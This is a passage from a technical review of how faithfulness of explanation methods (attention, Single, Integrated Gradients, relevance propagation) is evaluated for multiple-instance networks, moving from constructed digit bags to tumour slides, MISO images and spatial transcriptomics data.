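On every bag in the marker data, the network that detects nines and the network that detects markers give the same output, so the presence of a nine predicts the marker network's output just as well as the absence of a marker does. A measure that uses only the networks' outputs on these bags therefore can't show which network an explanation fits. That would require a bag with both a nine and a marker, or with neither, and such bags are unrealistic by the standard of the data.

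Tests without ground truth also involve many choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, point out that there is no way to find the best settings without known answers. Researchers usually copy settings from similar studies, and the freedom to choose them makes it possible to manipulate the results.

### Checking what the network relies on

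Constructed bags make it easy to check whether the network needs the key instances before grading its explanation. The tester replaces all the key instances in each positive test bag with irrelevant ones, keeping the bag the same size, and runs the network again. If the output stays positive, the network did not need the key instances, and a label-based score for that bag does not measure faithfulness. The marker network would fail this check on every ordinary positive bag. For an AND rule, the tester should replace one type of key instance at a time, since removing either type should make the bag negative.

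*GInX-Eval* (2023) includes a related check for graph networks. It tests the designated ground truth as if it were another explanation and compares it with a random ranking and an inverted one. If the ground truth does no better than the random ranking, there is little reason to grade other explanations against it.

Replacing the key instances as a group shows that the network needs some of them, but not how many. A network that relies only on the clearest nine in each bag would pass. The check also misses suppressors, unless the tester replaces irrelevant instances as well and confirms that the output stays the same.

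A perturbation test can supplement the label-based score. If an explanation scores well against the labels but badly under perturbation, it probably matches the rule without describing the network. If it scores badly against the labels but well under perturbation, the network may have learned something other than the rule. However, in the marker network's ordinary positive bags, removing instances never changes the output, so every ranking gets the same perturbation score.

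Perturbation tests can also fail to reject unfaithful explanations. Azzolin and colleagues used their manipulated networks to measure how often existing tests reject explanations known to be unfaithful. One test, which swaps everything outside the explanation for the corresponding part of another graph, rejected about 99% of the unfaithful explanations for molecules but at most 3% of those for the coloured graphs. Another test, which removes the explanation itself, rejected only about 5% for molecules. Their own test, which allows every kind of perturbation, rejected at least 94% for molecules but only about half for the coloured graphs. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, that an explanation may be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

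A better-designed dataset can rule out some shortcuts in advance. For the marker, it would include all four kinds of bag in the table. More generally, a designer can make pairs of bags that are identical except that the negative bag has an irrelevant instance in place of the positive bag's key instance. A network that labels both bags correctly must have responded to the key instance, because nothing else differs. This works even if the designer hasn't foreseen every shortcut, but only for pairs that the network labels correctly and bags in which a single instance decides the label.

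The bags of Haab and colleagues are safer than the marker data in this respect because their instances are drawn at random. Under the standard rule, only the presence of key instances then distinguishes positive bags from negative ones. A network that is accurate on new bags must therefore respond to key instances in some way, although it may not respond to all of them. With real data, an accurate network may rely on something else. In the malware data tested by Pevný and colleagues, for example, the network could classify programs by date, which the data's designers had not planned.

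Even with good data and an accurate network, a high score doesn't show that the explanation reflects what the network learned, because the key instances may simply stand out. *Feature salience* (2026) trained networks on images with faint watermarks linked to the class, images with watermarks unrelated to it, and images with no watermarks. The explanation methods behaved much like filters that detect edges. They also gave the watermarks much less importance when smaller numbers represented brighter pixels. The paper concludes that the explanations depended more on how the test image looked than on what the network had learned.

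To test for this problem, one can run a control experiment that applies the explanation method to an untrained network, or to one trained on random labels, and calculates the same score. Chaszczewicz describes such an experiment on images, in which most of the methods produced similar pictures whether or not the network had learned anything. If the IAUC on bags is just as high for an untrained network, the score measures how conspicuous the key instances are.

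One can also set a network's parameters by hand so that its mechanism is known, as in the earlier example with reversed attention weights. Removing all the key instances makes this network classify the bag as negative, while removing all the others doesn't. The network therefore relies on the key instances, and its IAUC of 0 reflects a bad explanation. But a hand-built marker network can also produce a low IAUC on a bag with both nines and a marker, even when its attention correctly goes to the marker.

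Small hand-built networks are much simpler than trained ones, so an explanation method that works on them may fail on trained ones. The network in *DT+GNN* learns a human-readable rule from data, but a result for it may not hold for networks of other designs. Even knowing a network's whole mechanism doesn't settle what "important" means. Rawal and colleagues criticise benchmarks that use the coefficients of a linear model as the correct explanation of every prediction, because the coefficients are the same for every input. In the example where X₁ + X₂ equals the label, both coefficients are 1, but the model's output is statistically independent of X₂.

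## From constructed bags to tissue slides

A ranking of explanation methods on digit bags matters only if it also holds on the data people want to explain, which for most of these methods is tissue slides. Nobody knows how important each patch of a real slide should be, so researchers usually use perturbation tests instead. Both the metric and the data then change, which makes it hard to tell why a ranking does or doesn't hold on slides.

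### Why a slide is a bag

A scanned slide can have more than a billion pixels, too many for a network to process at once. The slide usually has a single label, such as a diagnosis or the result of a genetic test. Outlining the relevant tissue by hand is expensive, and for some labels even pathologists don't know what to outline. Multiple-instance learning needs only the slide's label. A program cuts the slide into patches, an image network with fixed parameters encodes them, and training adjusts only the pooling and the classifier.

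The slides that Hense and colleagues used had about 350 times as many patches as their digit bags had images. A patch is also harder to identify than a digit. A benign high-grade adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma, for example, can look alike in a single patch. Neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other, while the images in a digit bag are drawn separately at random.

The label rule is the largest difference. The standard rule fits tumour detection well, since a slide is positive if any part of it contains a tumour, but for most other labels nobody can write the rule down.

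### Eight tests on real slides

Hense and colleagues chose four datasets:

- *CAMELYON16* has 400 slides of lymph nodes, of which 160 contain metastases.
- *NSCLC* has 529 slides of one subtype of lung cancer and 512 of another, and the network has to tell them apart.
- *HNSC HPV* has 433 slides of head and neck tumours, of which 43 come from patients infected with human papillomavirus (HPV).
- *LUAD TP53* has 529 slides of lung tumours, of which 263 have a mutation in the gene TP53.

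They trained an attention-pooling network and a transformer on each. In the perturbation test, they removed the patches in steps of 1%. The table gives the average AUPC (lower is better).

| Data | Network | Random | Attention | Single | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | attention pooling | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
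| NSCLC | attention pooling | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| HNSC HPV | attention pooling | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| LUAD TP53 | attention pooling | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| CAMELYON16 | transformer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| NSCLC | transformer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| HNSC HPV | transformer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
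| LUAD TP53 | transformer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

Relevance propagation came first in all eight tests, as it had in five of the six digit tests. For attention pooling, the rest of the ranking was also fairly similar to that in the digit tests. Averaged over the tasks, Single and Integrated Gradients took second and third place on both kinds of data, though in opposite orders, and Gradient×Input and attention took the last two places.

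For the transformer, Integrated Gradients fell from third of the five methods on the digits to last on the slides. Its digit scores were between 0.72 and 0.82, well above chance. On the slides its AUPC was between 0.88 and 1.00, about the same as removing patches at random. The transformer design can't fully explain the drop, because the method worked well on the same type of network with the digits. But the number of instances, the image network, the label rule and the metric also changed, so the results don't show which of them was responsible.

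Single also worked poorly with the transformer. In one HPV slide, the network's output was close to 0 for the whole slide but between 0.95 and 0.97 for every patch on its own, so the patch scores did little to explain the slide's prediction. Hense and colleagues saw the same pattern in various other slides.

### What happens on a slide without a tumour

With attention pooling on CAMELYON16, the attention weights had an average AUPC of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.46. This is close to 0.48, the largest standard deviation possible for values between 0 and 1 with that average, so most slides must have scored close to 0 or close to 1.

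A likely reason is that the test combines two kinds of slide. Removing the tumour from a slide that has one should change the prediction. Under the standard rule, removing tissue from a tumour-free slide can't make it positive, so a perfect network would give every ranking an AUPC of about 1. About 60% of the slides in the collection are tumour-free. If attention scored near 0 on all the tumour slides and near 1 on all the others, its average would be about 0.6, not far from the actual figure. Attention may therefore have found the tumours well and scored poorly because of the tumour-free slides. This is a guess, because Hense and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds of slide separately.

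The same arithmetic shows that the transformer did not follow the standard rule exactly. Relevance propagation had an average AUPC of 0.29 on it. Even if every tumour slide scored 0, the tumour-free slides can't have averaged much more than 0.5 if they made up 60% of the test. Removing patches from them therefore lowered the network's confidence that they were healthy. The network may have used some tissue as evidence of health, or its output may have changed because the test creates unusual partial slides. In either case, the explanation gets credit for patches that are unimportant under the label rule.

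### Sixty settings

The most recent large comparison, by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, comes from largely the same research group. It combines ten datasets with three types of bag network and two image networks for encoding the patches, which makes 60 settings. The researchers kept the four datasets above and added six with numerical labels. For two of these, the bag network uses breast cancer slides to predict either the activity of a gene called AURKA or a score for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a fault in DNA repair. For the other four, it predicts how long patients with breast, brain, kidney or colorectal cancer survive.

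They call the area between their two removal curves the *symmetric relevance gain*, or SRG:

SRG = AUPC(lowest scores first) − AUPC(highest scores first)

A good explanation should have a high AUPC in the first order, which removes unimportant patches first, and a low AUPC in the second. Suppose that a tenth of the patches support the prediction, and that the output is 1 while any of them remain and 0 once they are all removed.

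| Ranking | AUPC, highest first | AUPC, lowest first | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reversed | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

AUPC alone can't distinguish a random ranking from a reversed one, but SRG can. This matters for interpreting the poor results for Integrated Gradients in 2024. On the TP53 slides with a transformer, removing patches at random gave an average AUPC of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the output sometimes fell early. Integrated Gradients gave an average of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the output almost never fell early. Its ranking may have been worse than random, with the supporting patches near the bottom.

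Each test removes the patches in 100 groups, so it takes about 200 runs of the network per heatmap, however large the slide. The SRG is in the units of the network's output, such as points of HRD score, so it can't be averaged across tasks. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues instead ranked the methods, including a random baseline, on each slide and averaged the ranks. They also calculated effect sizes from paired comparisons. Both measures show how consistently one method beats another rather than by how much.

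Over all settings, Single had the best average rank, 1.8 out of 7, followed by relevance propagation at 2.1 and Integrated Gradients at 2.8. Attention, Gradient×Input and squared gradients were far behind, at between 4.4 and 5.9. The winner depended mostly on the task and the type of network. (Mamba networks, the third type, read the patches as a long sequence before pooling them with attention.)

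| Settings | Best method |
|---|---|
| Classification | Single and relevance propagation, about equal |
| Numerical measurements | Single, by a clear margin |
| Survival | Single, by a smaller margin |
| Attention pooling | Single |
| Mamba | Single |
| Transformer | relevance propagation |

These results partly reverse those of 2024, when relevance propagation beat Single in all eight tests. The two methods are now about equal on classification. The datasets are the same, but the metric has changed and newer image networks encode the patches. A lead that disappears under such changes is too small to support a general ranking of the two methods, whether it comes from digits or slides.

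Integrated Gradients changed position too, joining the leading group overall, although it was still considerably worse than the other two leaders on classification. Attention was not in the leading group. The digit tests, with 30 digits in a bag, had shown the same division for both types of network. They predicted this division in the large slide comparison better than the earlier slide tests did. It is therefore the part of the digit ranking with the most support from real data.

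The choice of method matters to anyone who tests new explanations against an existing one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes Integrated Gradients as a widely used reference for faithfulness. The 2024 results with transformers are a reason to check it before using it that way. For relevance propagation, the paper recommends that users report the propagation rules they chose, compare the results with perturbation tests, and check whether the results stay consistent across patient groups and scanners.

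### Why attention did so badly

In many settings, attention was barely more faithful than a random ranking. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues conclude that attention heatmaps rarely compete with the leading methods. This is fair to say of attention as an explanation of why the output was high or low, but it doesn't show that the weights miss the relevant tissue.

In a survival network, some patches of a slide may raise the predicted risk while others lower it by as much. If attention ranks all of these patches above the irrelevant ones but mixes the two kinds, removing patches in this order takes away evidence on both sides, so the output hardly moves and the SRG is close to zero. Attention then scores no better than random, even though it ranks every relevant patch above the irrelevant ones. The digit tests showed this effect directly, since attention was almost as good as Single at finding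 supporting evidence but failed on opposing evidence. The effect also fits the slide results, in which attention was more competitive on classification than on the numerical labels.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, separated the two effects. Explanations for a particular class clearly outperformed attention, but their lead was much smaller when the comparison removed their information about the class. Part of their advantage therefore came from that information rather than from finding the relevant parts of the image more accurately.

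The same study found that the ranking of methods depended on whether the perturbation test deleted or inserted parts of an image, and on what replaced the deleted parts. When the replacement was a fixed grey value, the explanation methods did about as well as random masking, probably because the altered scans looked unlike anything in the training data.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that bags avoid this problem because one can simply leave patches out. Their training procedure supports this argument for bag size, since the networks trained on samples of 2,048 patches and must also handle whole slides. A slide of 10,000 patches shrinks to the size of a training bag only after about 80% of its patches are removed. But a random sample of 2,048 patches contains some of every common tissue in the slide, while the patches left during a perturbation test may contain no tumour. The networks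 never trained on tumour slides with all the tumour removed. At the final step, when no patches remain, the network receives a list of zeros instead of a bag.

They advise repeating the comparison for each new application instead of relying on a published ranking. This is sensible because the results vary so much, and 200 runs per heatmap is feasible. But the comparison doesn't show whether a faithful heatmap reflects anything true about the disease.

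In one of their own examples, they used relevance propagation on a transformer that predicts HPV infection, took the top 10% of patches from each positive slide, and grouped the slides by the kinds of cell in those patches. In one group, the patches had many immune cells inside the tumour, which is a known sign of HPV. In another, the immune cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil, where HPV tumours often start. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the organ instead of the infection. A third group included five infected slides in which a pathologist could see no typical signs of HPV. The network may be using a sign that pathologists don't know or a shortcut that nobody has noticed, and the heatmap would pass a perturbation test in either case.

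### Outlines drawn by pathologists

In tumour detection, a pathologist can outline the tumour, and under the standard rule the patches inside the outline are the key instances. Explanations can therefore be scored with label-based metrics again, as Javed and colleagues did when they compared signed scores with attention on lymph node slides.

*DTFD-MIL* (2022) trained an ordinary attention network and drew two kinds of heatmap for parts of five CAMELYON16 slides. One showed the attention weights, and the other showed tumour probabilities that the paper derives for each patch from the same network. The probabilities matched the tumours better. In slides without a tumour, the attention heatmaps always had strong false alarms, most of which disappeared in the probability maps.

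The scaling of the heatmaps explains some of this. For each slide, the paper set the lowest attention weight to 0 and the highest to 1, so some patch appears at full strength even in slides with no tumour. Attention weights also add up to 1 in every bag, so they can show how much weight a network gave each patch relative to the rest of the slide, but not that it found no tumour. A doctor who reads them as a tumour map will be misled on healthy tissue, whatever the scaling. The IAUC can't detect this fault because it is undefined for slides without key instances.

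Outlines are also an incomplete ground truth. Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick (2022), in *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers and Their Explanations*, point out that outlines record only what experts already know to look for. If a network relies on a real sign of disease outside the outline, the test counts this as an error. Experts also often disagree about where to draw the outlines, and they may be unable to draw any for a label such as a TP53 mutation, whose effects on tissue are largely unknown.

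Tasks with good outlines also tend to be easy. In the 2026 comparison, the networks classified CAMELYON16 with AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. With attention pooling and one of the two image networks, attention, Integrated Gradients and the two simpler gradient methods did not differ significantly in faithfulness. CAMELYON16 was the only dataset on which the leading group was not always clearly ahead of the other methods. A ranking against tumour outlines is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks, for which people need explanations more.

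### Generated images

Another approach keeps the known answer of a constructed bag and adds the difficulties of slides one at a time. Xu and colleagues add ambiguity by building handwriting bags from real images that are hard to tell apart, with known key instances. Machiraju and colleagues add size and spatial structure. Their program, MISO, generates large greyscale images whose class depends on objects it has placed, so the location of the evidence is certain.

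The first benchmark made with it, MISO-1, has six scenarios, each with about 100 images for training and 100 for testing. The scenarios differ in how much a single patch reveals.

- In three scenarios, the objects in the two classes have different brightness. Any patch that shows part of an object gives away the class.
- In "guilty superpixels", both classes contain bright shapes, but only the positive class has dark circles inside them. This is the standard rule, since one circle is enough to make an image positive.
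- In "morphological differences", all the images of one class contain the same large shape, and those of the other contain various different shapes. All the shapes are equally bright, so a patch from the middle of one reveals nothing.
- In "fractal morphologies", the positive class contains many small copies of a shape, packed inside the outline of the large one.

A second benchmark, MISO-2, uses images derived from real tissue and combines several of these properties.

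Machiraju and colleagues compared a simple network with attention to a standard image network. The network with attention identified the relevant objects in all seven scenarios, while the standard network failed in six. The researchers recommend using such tests to choose among networks that classify equally well. This addresses the weakness that Haab and colleagues found in choosing by accuracy.

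The result is weaker evidence about attention as an explanation method. The two networks differ in both what they learn and how they are explained, so a failure may come from the learning or the explanation. The comparison also doesn't show how often attention would fail across many training runs of the same network, which is how the silent failures were found. For shapes, an object's location doesn't show how important each patch is. If the class depends on a shape's outline, a faithful explanation could mark only the edges, and a test that requires the whole object to be marked would penalise it.

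### Tissue with a measured answer

An experiment on gene activity by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues comes closest to using constructed bags made of real tissue. *Spatial transcriptomics* measures how active each gene is at many points across a tissue sample. The researchers divided four breast cancer slides with these measurements into pieces of up to 10 × 10 patches. Each piece was a bag, and its label was the total activity of one gene across its patches. A transformer learned to predict this total from the images, without seeing the measurements for single patches. The researchers trained it on pieces from three slides and tested it on the fourth.

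Here, unlike in most work on slides, the label rule is known. Write eᵢ for the measured activity of patch i. The label of any collection S of patches is then

v(S) = Σ eᵢ, summed over the patches in S

Adding patch i to any collection raises the label by eᵢ, so its Shapley value is eᵢ. Removing it from the full bag lowers the label by the same amount, and a bag containing only patch i has the label eᵢ. So the definitions of importance that conflict under the AND and XOR rules agree here. The measurements also rank the patches, and the digit tasks of Hense and colleagues lack such a ranking.

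For the gene FASN, the heatmaps from relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and Single had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measured activity on three of the four slides. On the fourth, Integrated Gradients and Single had moderate correlations, and relevance propagation had a lower one. For ERBB2, the three methods had correlations of 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, around 0.3 on another and about 0.15 on the last. Attention had lower correlations for both genes.

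The methods that did well in the perturbation tests also agreed more closely with biological measurements. This is the best evidence so far that the leading methods' explanations can be accurate about the tissue as well as the network, but it comes from four slides and two genes. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues chose the genes partly because a network could predict them well. The bags also had at most 100 patches, far fewer than a whole slide.

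The way they calculated the correlations may also favour some methods. They put the pieces of each slide back together and compared the whole heatmap with the whole map of gene activity. A method could do fairly well by giving every patch in an active piece the same high score, without locating the activity inside the piece. Attention can't benefit from this, because its weights add up to about the same total in every piece, whether or not the gene is active there. Calculating the correlation within each piece and then averaging would remove both the benefit to other methods and the disadvantage to attention.
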